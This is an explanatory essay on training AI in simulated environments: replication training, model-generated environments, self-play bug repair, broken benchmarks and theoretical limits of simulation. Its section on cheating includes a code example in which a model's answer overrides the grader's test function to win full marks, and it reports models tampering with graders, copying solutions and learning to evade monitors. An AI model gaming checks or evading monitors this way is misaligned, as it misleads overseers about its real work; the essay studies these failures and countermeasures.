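Mechanize, a startup that develops RL environments, says it aims to fully automate the economy. The argument is that much valuable work happens on computers, where developers can copy the workplace and grade the results. A model that has practised enough kinds of work should be able to do kinds it has never seen.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), note that earlier language models needed separate training for each task, while GPT-3 could do many tasks simply because it had learned from so much text. They expect reinforcement learning across thousands of environments to produce the same general ability.

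They also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of continuous work to solve them. Developers would have to scale up this kind of training roughly a thousandfold to use as much computation as they do when training a model to imitate text. This suggests about 6,000 years of work, and the founders consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude.

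People could hardly write that many tasks by hand. If each one takes a person eight hours to do, 10,000 years of continuous work is about 11 million tasks. Writing them at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion.

Mechanize proposes *replication training*, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Plenty of software is available to copy, and the model's program can be checked against the original. Barnett and colleagues think this would teach models to follow long instructions exactly and to recover from mistakes during projects that take a person months. They concede that good tests are hard to write and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all work, because a brilliant programmer may still be a poor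 manager.

Mechanize says its environments will cover tasks without clear criteria for success, but replication training works because its criterion for success is unusually clear.

Barber and Denain's interviews give less reason for confidence. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. A laboratory researcher complained that many website clones are too buggy to be useful. Most interviewees make or use environments, so they have little reason to exaggerate these problems.

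Researchers outside the companies that sell training environments also take the approach seriously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that data from a model's own interactions, in simulation and in the world, might overcome a shortage of training data fairly smoothly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning from attempts whose results are checked has worked in mathematics and coding, and says the key question is how widely it generalises.

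### Environments that models write

The cheapest way to get thousands of environments is to have a language model write them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, started with the names of 100 popular websites. OpenAI's GPT-5 used these to generate 1,000 settings, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for each. For each setting, it then wrote a database, about 35 tools for using it, and code to check the database after each attempt at a task. If any code crashed, GPT-5 was given the error message and tried again. Each environment cost about 57 cents. Other sets are smaller, and *EnvSched* (2026) lists two with 85 and 191 environments.

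Two language models inspected a sample of 100 environments. One found bugs in 74 and the other in 83, though most bugs affected only a few functions. They classified 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, as impossible to complete.

Wang and colleagues trained three small models in 526 of the environments and then tested them on three benchmarks they hadn't trained on. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data. For comparison, they also trained models with GPT-5 playing the environment, so that it made up the response to each action and no database existed. These are the scores of the middle-sized model, in per cent:

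| Benchmark | Before training | After training in coded environments | After training with GPT-5 as the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 65.9 | 52.5 |
| τ²-bench | 26.4 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 |

Skill from the coded environments therefore carried over to software the model hadn't seen, but most of the gain was on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the score rose from 53.6% to 80.3% on tasks that needed the fewest function calls, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on those that needed the most. Some of the gain on easy tasks may come from learning to write function calls in the correct format, which the training rewarded separately. The model also got slightly worse at recognising when none of its tools could help, probably because the training penalised refusals.

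Variety mattered here as it did for AdA. The smallest model became much worse when trained in only ten environments, improved substantially with 100, and improved further with 526. It is too early to tell whether the gains would continue up to 10,000 years of tasks, particularly the hard ones. The AllSpark Team's *Skill2Env* (2026) also reports improvements across a broad range of benchmarks, using a method that made tasks harder when the model solved them too easily. In that study, the model imitated 1,500 successful attempts instead of learning by trial and error.

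Using GPT-5 as the environment requires no code. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a language model can produce realistic responses without access to the real software. Keeping those responses consistent is difficult. If a shopper removes an umbrella from her basket and applies a voucher, every later response has to reflect both changes. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven leading models as simulators and found that they did much worse when an action changed something than when it only displayed information. The problem is similar to the disappearing door in Genie, and a database avoids it by storing the basket.

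### A model that breaks code and repairs it

Self-play can supply coding tasks too. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model play two roles. As the injector, it explores a real code repository, works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. A program checks that the bug is real and that each changed file contributes to it. As the solver, the model then receives the broken code and the missing tests, and tries to fix the bug.

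The solver's reward is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector loses a point for an invalid bug and 0.8 points for one that the solver always or never fixes. For any other bug, if $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, its reward is

$$r = 1 - 1.8\,s$$

The injector receives a reward of 0.78 for a bug that the solver fixes in one attempt out of eight, but only 0.1 for a bug that the solver fixes half the time. Its reward is therefore highest for bugs that are very hard but still possible to fix.

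Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of tasks from real software projects. Its scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points, and throughout training it did better than a copy trained on human-written bug reports and tests. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the skill carried over to a new kind of instruction. That skill was still repairing code, and nothing in the results justifies the word "superintelligent" in the paper's title.

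Rewarding the injector for any valid bug worked almost as well as using the formula. The model did worse when it trained only on a fixed collection of old bugs, so a fresh supply of bugs seems to matter more than careful control of their difficulty.

People wrote the repositories. Wei and colleagues think this is essential, because someone who practised only with a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but little about how people build large programs.

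In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) also had one model create and repair bugs, but with less human guidance. The model worked on small programs and could edit them in any way. It got better at fixing bugs from language models, but its performance on bugs that people had written improved at first and then declined. The bugs it created became more and more peculiar because tests can detect whether a program is broken, but not whether a programmer would ever break it that way.

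They corrected this with 900 realistic bugs. The injector earned extra reward for creating similar bugs, and the solver practised on some of the 900 directly. Compared with plain self-play, the average repair rate rose by 7 percentage points, and the rate on bugs that people had helped create rose by 3.4 points. Wei and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their injector mainly deleted code or undid past changes in real projects. *SWE-growth* (2026) points out that a particular model may learn nothing from even a realistic, valid bug, so some newer methods also select tasks by how much the model can learn from them.

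### How a model cheats on a test

All these methods are open to reward hacking. For example, the task might be to write a function that finds the second-largest number in a list.

```python
# The grader runs this first
def run_tests():
    assert Solution().second_largest([3, 9, 5]) == 5
    assert Solution().second_largest([8, 2]) == 2

# Then it runs the model's answer
class Solution:
    def second_largest(self, numbers):
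        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass

# Finally, the grader runs the tests
run_tests()
```

The model's function always returns 0, which is wrong. But its answer also replaces the grader's `run_tests()` with one that does nothing. The last line then runs without an error, and the grader awards full marks. If this is the only attempt in a group of 16 to pass, its advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, so training strongly reinforces it.

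*Steering RL Training* studies this loophole in a coding environment and argues that researchers could easily leave a similar one by accident. Like the evolved programs that exploited simulator bugs, a model that exploits the loophole gets a high score without learning a useful skill.

Models also cheat in other ways when the software is real. The US standards agency NIST describes models that found a bug's fix by searching the repository's later history. Researchers have also tested models on versions of common benchmarks that could be passed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

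*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined how the team's own model behaved during coding tasks. The model passed 60% of the tasks overall. It tampered with the grading code in 8% of its attempts, and those attempts succeeded only 41% of the time. In another 4%, it retrieved an existing solution, and those attempts succeeded 72% of the time. Training would tend to reinforce retrieving solutions, because those attempts succeeded more often than the model's attempts overall.

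Skill at cheating can also carry over to new situations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that two models trained on examples of some exploits found about 35% of a set of new kinds of exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, one model still used about 25% of the set and the other less than 5%.

### Broken tasks and inflated scores

A grader can also be wrong when nobody cheats. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, partly because models had increasingly been trained on material from SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Its AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks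 (27.4%), and a review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

Some tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular way of writing the code. Others checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Some instructions left out necessary information, and some suggested the wrong behaviour.

Like many training environments, the SWE-bench Pro benchmark takes its tasks from the history of software projects and checks solutions with tests. Training on a task whose tests reject every correct solution wastes computation, and tests that check too little teach the model to stop early. The Qwen Team found many more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved, so developers who select hard tasks may collect broken ones.

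The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers' count is right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. In about 9% of the benchmark, the main fault was tests that checked too little. To pass the other broken tasks, a model had to guess unstated requirements or already know the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

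Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

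| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success rewards exploits that would be useless in a real job. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

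### Closing the loopholes

The simplest countermeasure is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Wei and colleagues deleted the repository's history before the solver started and restored the original test files before grading, so the solver gained nothing by changing them. Developers can also cut off internet access when a task doesn't need it. These measures are easy to apply and effective against known loopholes, but a more capable model may find others.

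Developers can also monitor how the model gets its answer. The Qwen Team filtered out unclear tasks and added a monitor that looked for cheating during each attempt. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The combined share therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, even though the model had become much better at the work. The team's review may not have recognised all the cheating.

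Monitoring can be fast. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a detector that adds only 8 milliseconds of delay. Given one cheating attempt and one honest one, it would rate the cheating attempt as more suspicious 99.7% of the time.

But a monitor that is highly accurate at the start may not stay that way, because a model that loses reward when caught can learn either to stop cheating or to hide it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) tested this only with a small, 4-billion-parameter model, which learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic mistakes. Monitors suppressed cheating better when they gave the model more information to learn from, but the model also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems could reduce cheating, perhaps because the model could then earn rewards honestly.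 Some of the improved monitors brought cheating back down to its level before training.

Office work is harder to grade because no set of tests can fully check whether a report or presentation is good. Wang and colleagues got their best results by giving a language-model grader both the record of an attempt and the changes in the database. On BFCLv3, the middle-sized model scored 65.9% with this combined grader, 60.0% with code alone and 55.5% with a language model alone. But such judges aren't fully consistent, and about 9% of GPT-5.1's verdicts flipped when it judged each of 100 attempts five times.

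The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed grader will remain effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the grader. For long software projects, where tests can't cover the whole specification, the team used another AI agent to inspect the finished code. Training on the work this agent selected gave better results than training on a random sample, but the team describes the agent's judgement as only approximate.

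## Why sceptics think simulation cannot replace the world

Much office work is already done in software, but most of the world isn't software, so somebody has to decide how a simulated policeman, rocket or army behaves. Sceptics can accept that AI may become superhuman inside a simulation, but they doubt that the simulation can contain enough of the world for that ability to be of much use outside it.

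The journalist Timothy B. Lee set out this case in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He published it in the first days of January 2024 (Understanding AI, *Sitemap*, 2024), before the Genie world models and reasoning models. Lee doesn't deny that simulation is useful, but he rejects the stronger claim that self-play in a simulated world can take AI far beyond human performance on real problems.

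### Is physics a larger game of chess?

Lee was replying to a reader, Isaac King. In November 2023, Lee had argued that people draw the wrong lesson from computer chess, because a chess program can look many moves ahead and most real problems don't allow that. King answered in a comment on Understanding AI that there is no sharp line between chess and real problems, because the real world also follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, and every "move" in it has a definite result.

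The obvious difference is size. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ particles. King thinks this matters less than it seems to, because chess is already too big to search completely. Looking ahead by only five moves for each side means considering

$$35^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}$$

lines of play. Chess programs succeeded by ignoring most of these lines and judging positions with rough rules, such as counting a rook as five points. People supplied those rules at first, and then AlphaZero learned better ones by playing itself. On King's view, a program could do the same with the world. It would simulate the physics, practise in the simulation, and learn which actions are worth considering.

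King doesn't think hidden information changes this. A StarCraft player can't see most of the opponent's army, but can assign probabilities to what it might contain and choose the action with the best average result. He regards geopolitics as the same kind of thing as a board game, only more complicated.

King is right that an enormous number of possibilities is not a barrier in itself, but the simulation is the weak point. A computer can apply the rules of chess exactly and with little computation, but nobody can apply the laws of physics to every particle in a city. An engineer has to use a simpler model instead, and can't tell from the laws which details are safe to leave out.

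### Policemen, missiles and rockets

Lee concedes that a simplified model is sometimes good enough. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and the hand then solved a real Rubik's Cube, though with significant caveats. But Lee thinks the difficulty of simulation grows very quickly with the complexity of the task, and he gives three reasons.

One reason is that many tasks involve other people. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has practised far more in simulation than on real roads, but at the time of Lee's essay its cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. Lee argues that to accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, a computer would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as his body, and simulating even one brain is far beyond today's computers. Running a company or negotiating a contract also depends on predicting what people will do.

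This requirement is too strict. Human drivers understand police officers without simulating anyone's neurons, and a program could also use a rough model of behaviour. Simulated offices used to train language models already do this when another language model plays the customer. But such a model has to be learned from data, so it will be accurate only where there are plenty of recordings of people in similar situations. Lee makes this point too when he adds that we don't have nearly enough data about what is in people's heads. This is the better half of his argument, because faster computers won't fix the lack of data.

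His second reason is that a simulation needs a starting point. Suppose China's leader wanted an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is, and whether the American public would support going to war. It couldn't deduce these facts from first principles, and China can't hold practice invasions to find out.

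King's method of assigning probabilities helps less here than it does in StarCraft. Suppose a plan works if the defender has 100 missiles and fails if it has 200, and the planners consider the two equally likely. They run the war game a million times, and the plan succeeds in about half the runs. That 50% comes from the probability they assumed, and another billion runs would give the same result. The simulation can still be useful, for instance by finding a second plan that works in both cases, but the planners can't use it to learn how many missiles the defender has.

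The third reason applies even when no minds or secrets are involved. An AI designing a rocket could build and launch thousands of them in simulation. It couldn't simulate them atom by atom, so somebody would have to decide what to leave out, which requires knowing how rockets fail. Someone may order a part that can't withstand the temperature, fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or someone may forget a step on the checklist before launch. A simulator could include any of these, but engineers who knew enough to include a mistake could usually avoid making it. The failures that matter are the ones nobody has thought of, and these could easily be missing from the simulator too.

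Lee's examples vary in strength. Sloshing follows from the laws of fluids, so a detailed enough simulation of the tank would show it even if the programmers had never heard of the problem. But the simulation will treat a supplier's faulty part as sound unless somebody has examined the real one, because the fault doesn't follow from any law.

In the comments on Lee's earlier article, one reader objected that engineers get even a new skyscraper design right the first time through calculation and simulation, without building a series of them and watching them fall down. They can do this because earlier tests and failures improved their models, to the point where a mature simulator can replace most tests of a new object. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, for example, collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 64 km/h because its engineers had calculated how hard the wind would push against the deck but not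 how it could make the deck twist. Engineers now check for this in wind tunnels and on computers. The reader's own advice, that an AI should "just look at past data", also relies on measurements that somebody has already made.

### Bodies, octopuses and situations

Lee objects that a simulator leaves out too much of the world. An older objection, which Francis Heylighen raised in his commentary on Chalmers's argument for a singularity, is that a mind may need contact with the world to be intelligent at all. Heylighen thinks an intelligent system needs a body and values, meaning a sense of what is worth pursuing, and that values require a rich environment. Without values, he suggests, an intelligence explosion would slow down and level off.

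Chalmers answered in 2012 that if bodies and culture are essential, "AI can simply build them in". An AI could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or programmers could simulate the physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. Simulating the surroundings would take more computing power, but he thinks the argument would otherwise still hold. He makes the same reply about values, since an AI in a rich environment would have the context that Heylighen says it needs. His rough timetable for brain emulation allows an extra century for bodies and environments.

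This is a fair defence of Chalmers's own argument, which only needs superintelligence within centuries, but a weaker defence of the simulation route. A robot body has to move in real time, so the AI would lose the speed that makes simulation attractive. A simulated culture would keep the speed, but its builders would have to know enough about real cultures to create it, which is the difficulty Lee describes.

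François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for neural networks, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his summary that "Intelligence is situational" and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He asks what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. It might do badly, judging by a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), in which Chollet writes that the brain comes with built-in assumptions about having hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that can follow an object, and needs them to start controlling a human body.

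He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that a program is given three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits. Each three-digit opening, such as 000, is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so the program will be right in 8 of the 16 cases whatever it guesses.

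But the theorem gives all 16 sequences equal weight, while in the real world some are more likely than others. If repetitive sequences are more common than the rest, a program that guesses "same as last time" will beat chance. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replies to Chollet that nobody needs an AI that can handle a completely random universe, only one that does better than people in this one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence general enough to be transformative.

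Every learner still relies on assumptions about its environment, and those assumptions have to be roughly right. The human brain's assumptions about hands and mouths came from millions of years of natural selection against bad ones. An agent bred in a simulator will acquire assumptions that suit the simulator. This is also a problem for Clune's hope that only the ability to learn has to carry over, because that ability depends on those assumptions.

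### Should AI train on real purchases?

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, June 2026) proposed commerce as a source of the real data that simulations lack. Ding and Wang call an AI's training "grounded" if an independent real-world check confirms the results, such as a payment clearing or a shipment arriving. They predict that training in real commercial environments with reliable checks will systematically beat training on pure simulation or on data that models generate for themselves. They expect models trained this way to learn more from each example, train longer before their data degenerates, and more often discover concepts that people don't have.

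Sceptics accept that simulation has worked well in places, but think it will fall short for three reasons. First, a simulator can only produce situations that its physics and library of objects allow, while a real market keeps producing situations that no designer foresaw. Second, a model trained in simulation is scored against the simulator's version of the truth, so errors it learns there come to light only later, in expensive real trials. Third, a simulator's designers have to write down the reward, and models exploit badly written rewards, whereas in a market the designers can observe what people actually buy and return.

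The last reason is weaker than the others because a sale is also a proxy. An agent rewarded for completed payments could learn to get them by misleading buyers. Ding and Wang acknowledge that any imperfect check limits what a model can gain from training against it.

The best-known part of their case is likely to be a formula. They describe an agent that buys goods in six steps: it finds suppliers, compares them, asks about custom orders, negotiates, pays, and checks the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole purchase succeeds with probability

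$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

At 80% per step, the figure falls to 26%. Ding and Wang say that this arithmetic is standard. They propose that platforms measure and publish the reliability of each step, much as web services publish their availability.

The 53% depends on the agent getting only one attempt at each step. With a second attempt, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the purchase 94% of the time. Ding and Wang reply that time and cost limit retries in practice, and some mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, are hard to undo. The figure also rises if failures cluster. If on half of all days every step succeeds, and on the other half each step succeeds 80% of the time, the average per step is still 90%, but 63% of purchases succeed.

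More importantly, the formula concerns reliability over many steps, not whether an AI learns more from the real world or from a simulation. It applies equally to real and simulated shops. If anything, the simulated shop has the advantage, because developers can make it return the same results every time and check every answer against its database, while real shopping sites shuffle their results and personalise their pages. The argument for the real shop has to rest on the other reasons, which have yet to be tested. Ding and Wang list five experiments, including a direct comparison of real, simulated and self-generated data, and state which results would make them withdraw their claims. The experiments are still proposals, and the scores Ding and Wang give to three example platforms are invented for illustration.

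Both authors work for Alibaba, whose wholesale marketplaces are the kind of platform they recommend for training AI. They say they endorse no specific platform and admit that their case is strongest for trade in goods between businesses. Their employer's interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to wait for the experiments, preferably run by independent researchers.

### What no amount of computation can add

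Although Lee, Heylighen, Chollet, and Ding and Wang argue against different things, they share the premise that a computer can work out the consequences of what it has been given but can't supply facts about the world that nobody put in.

Information theory has an exact version of this, the *data-processing inequality*. Let $X$ be a fact about the world, $Y$ the data that a computer receives, and $Z$ whatever the computer produces from that data. If the computer has no other contact with the fact, then

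$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing either $X$ or $Y$ reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing the data can preserve or reduce this information, but never increase it.

If a defender has either 100 or 200 missiles, with equal probability, war planners are missing one bit of information. A spy who is right 80% of the time reports that the number is 100, which gives them about 0.28 bits. The planners can feed the report into any war game, run the game on any computer, and train any neural network on the results, but their best guess about the number will still be right only 80% of the time. To do better, they need another observation. If a second spy, equally good and independent of the first, also reports 100, the probability that the number is 100 rises to 94%.

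In a simulation, $Y$ includes everything that went into the simulator as well as everything the learner started with. A learner can therefore gain a lot of information from a simulator built on measurements the learner has never seen. For example, a self-driving program can learn from simulated traffic how often people brake suddenly if the programmers took the frequency from real roads. But it can't learn about a driving habit that the programmers didn't know about and their data didn't capture.

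### Why AlphaZero is not a counterexample

The data processing inequality seems to rule out too much. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and developed a better understanding of the game than people had reached in centuries of play. If processing can't add information, it is unclear where that understanding came from.

What AlphaZero learned about chess came from the rules, which determine the result of perfect play from any position, even though nobody has worked it out for most positions. In the theorem's terms, somebody who has the rules has no uncertainty about that result. AlphaZero's training therefore added no information about chess, and the inequality holds.

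But the theorem counts a fact as known if an unlimited computer could derive it, however much work that takes. Real learners have limited computing power. For example, 8,051 is the product of two prime numbers. That sentence contains all the information needed to identify them, but most readers can't name them until they do some arithmetic or are told that they are 83 and 97. Working them out adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it lets readers use information they couldn't use before. With a number several hundred digits long, the work could take the fastest ordinary computers longer than anyone is willing to wait.

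A learner with limited computing power can therefore gain much usable knowledge from rules it already has. AlphaZero did this in chess by playing against itself, and its network stored the results in a form that could judge a new position in a fraction of a second. The proof that checkers is a draw was also implicit in the rules.

This also shows where sceptics sometimes go too far. A reply to a reader on Understanding AI, apparently by Lee, says that in most fields AI-generated data can only summarise what is already in the training set, and that new knowledge requires interaction with the outside world. That is true of the number of missiles, but not of mathematics, where AlphaProof generated millions of proofs that nobody had written down, or of any other field whose rules people know but haven't fully explored.

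Most practical problems contain some of each:

| Problem | What computation can work out | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The best move against perfect play | The habits of a particular opponent |
| Repairing code | Whether a change passes the tests | Whether the program does what its users want |
| Designing a rocket | How fuel moves in a tank of known shape | Whether a supplier's part matches its description |
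| Driving | How far a car travels before it stops | What a police officer means by a gesture |
| Planning a war | How a plan fares against a stated number of missiles | How many missiles there are |

### How much is in the data already?

The inequality limits what an AI can learn without new observations, but it cannot be used to calculate how high that limit is. People have recorded an enormous amount about the world and have probably drawn only some of the conclusions that the records support. King points out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a day. A system that could draw better conclusions from existing records might far surpass human experts before it needed a new experiment.

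King goes too far when he suggests that an AI trained on such data to predict physics could predict human behaviour as a side effect, since humans are physical. Particle collisions are evidence about the rules that all matter follows, but a particular voter's opinion of a war in Taiwan depends on how the matter in her brain is arranged. Collisions contain no information about that arrangement, so Lee's problem of starting conditions remains however many of them the AI is trained on.

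Missing information also limits people. A human general doesn't know how many missiles the enemy has either, and a human manager has to guess what customers want. An AI could outperform both with the same incomplete facts if it reasoned better from them. The missing information would still limit its advantage, by an amount that depends on the problem. Better reasoning could help a lot in mathematics, but perhaps very little in guessing a number that only the enemy knows.

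The two sides moved closer together during the debate. In a reply to Lee's essay on Understanding AI, a commenter who is evidently King writes that they don't disagree very strongly about what simulation can do. He expects a superintelligence to run better simulations than human engineers, but "it will certainly still need external data". Lee would not be surprised if AI helped to build much better simulators, but he expects it to collect the data for them by the same slow methods as everyone else. They still disagree about how many real tests a very capable AI would need. One reader argued in the earlier discussion that the number doesn't have to be zero, only small enough for the AI to finish its tests before people can respond. Neither the theorem nor the comparison with chess establishes how many tests are needed, which depends on how accurate a simulator has to be for each task.

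## Does skill learned in simulation carry over to the world?

The accuracy a simulator needs depends partly on the length of the task, because small errors have more chances to matter in a long task. The *simulation lemma*, a theorem in reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's results in a simulator can differ from its results in the world. It is a useful starting point for claim B, that simulated ability carries over, because it separates the effect of the simulator's errors from the effect of the task's length.

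### The simulation lemma

Suppose a robot has to complete a task in $H$ steps. At every step, whatever the robot does, the simulator gives a wrong result with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds in the world, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its chance in the simulator. Then

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H$$

To see why, suppose two copies of the robot start in the same position, one in the simulator and one in the world. The probability that they are still in the same situation is at least $1-\varepsilon$ after one step and $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ after $n$ steps. As long as their situations match, they succeed or fail together, so their success rates can differ by at most the probability that their situations have diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024) base their proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* on this overlap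 between the two runs.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the success rates can differ by about 10 percentage points over 100 steps and 63 points over 1,000. (The six-step purchase that Ding and Wang describe follows the same arithmetic.)

Developers also use the simulator to choose a policy, which can double the damage. Write $B$ for the bound above, $\pi^*$ for the best policy in the world and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy in the simulator. Then

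$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi^*) + B \;\le\; \hat J(\hat\pi) + B \;\le\; J(\hat\pi) + 2B$$

The first and last steps apply the lemma, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest simulated score. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 80% of the time in the world but only 71% in the simulator. A reckless one succeeds 62% of the time in the world and 71.4% in the simulator. Both errors are within the 100-step bound, but the developers would pick the reckless policy and give up 18 points of real-world success. Over 1,000 steps, twice the bound is 126 points, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100 points.

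Older versions of the lemma allowed even more error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits the classic statement to Kearns and Singh (2002). In that version, the possible error grows with the square of the task's length, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof counts the same probability more than once, as if a run that had already gone wrong could go wrong again. For a task that gives up to one point per step for 10,000 steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the older bound allows an error of about 50,000 points, five times the total available, while Lobel and Parr's allows about 9,000.

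They also proved that nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing how developers train simulators, since a cleverer analysis of the gap won't shrink it.

### A worst case, not a forecast

The example in Lobel and Parr's proof has two states, one good and one bad. In the true world, an agent in the good state stays there and earns a point at every step. In the inaccurate model, it drops into the bad state with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and can never get out.

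Few real tasks are so unforgiving. A walking robot whose foot lands a centimetre from the predicted spot can adjust its next step, so the error disappears instead of ruining the rest of the walk. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats this difference mathematically for worlds without randomness. Suppose the simulator adds an error of at most $e$ at each step, and each step multiplies any existing difference between the simulated and real positions by at most $L$. After $t$ steps the difference is at most

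$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1})$$

With $e$ = 1 millimetre and $L = 0.9$, the difference never exceeds 10 millimetres, however long the task lasts. With $L = 1.1$, the limit on the difference after 100 steps is 138 metres. The first case is like a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and the second is like a pencil balanced on its tip. Skill can therefore transfer much better on one task than on another, even if the tasks are the same length and their simulators are equally accurate.

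The same analysis separates errors about what happens next from errors about the reward. Small reward errors add up from step to step, while an error about what happens next can also change every later step. But the reward error isn't small when the reward comes from a flawed grader that a model can fool completely.

The other complication works against developers. The lemma assumes that the simulator is accurate in every situation the policy reaches, but developers usually check it against recordings of past behaviour, and training changes that behaviour. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for this case, where the error depends on both the simulator's inaccuracy on the recorded data and how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. That departure will probably be large if the new policy is much better than the old one.

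Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed half the time in the world, and the simulator misjudges each of them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the best simulated score will appear to succeed about 66% of the time. The extra 16 points are error, and searching through more policies would add to them. Optimisation therefore tends to favour policies that the simulator overrates, even when its errors are random. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, as its title suggests, proposes training the simulator to be accurate for the policies that would expose its worst errors.

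### Three remedies

The most common remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random, which roboticists call *domain randomisation*. For each attempt, the program draws a new value for a table's friction, say between 0.3 and 0.9, instead of fixing it at 0.6. It does the same for weights, lighting and motor delays. As with training in many generated worlds, the policy then can't rely on any one value being right.

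Ranges that are too narrow leave out the real table, while ranges that are too wide make the task harder than it needs to be and can teach the robot to be timid. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares three ways of setting them for a robot hand. These are success rates in per cent:

| How the ranges are set | Pick and place, simulated | Pick and place, real | Stacking, simulated | Stacking, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
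| Ordinary randomisation | 93.2 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 58.3 |
| Automatic randomisation | 94.1 | 78.2 | 85.3 | 65.1 |
| Tuning with a large pretrained model | 96.8 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 85.7 |

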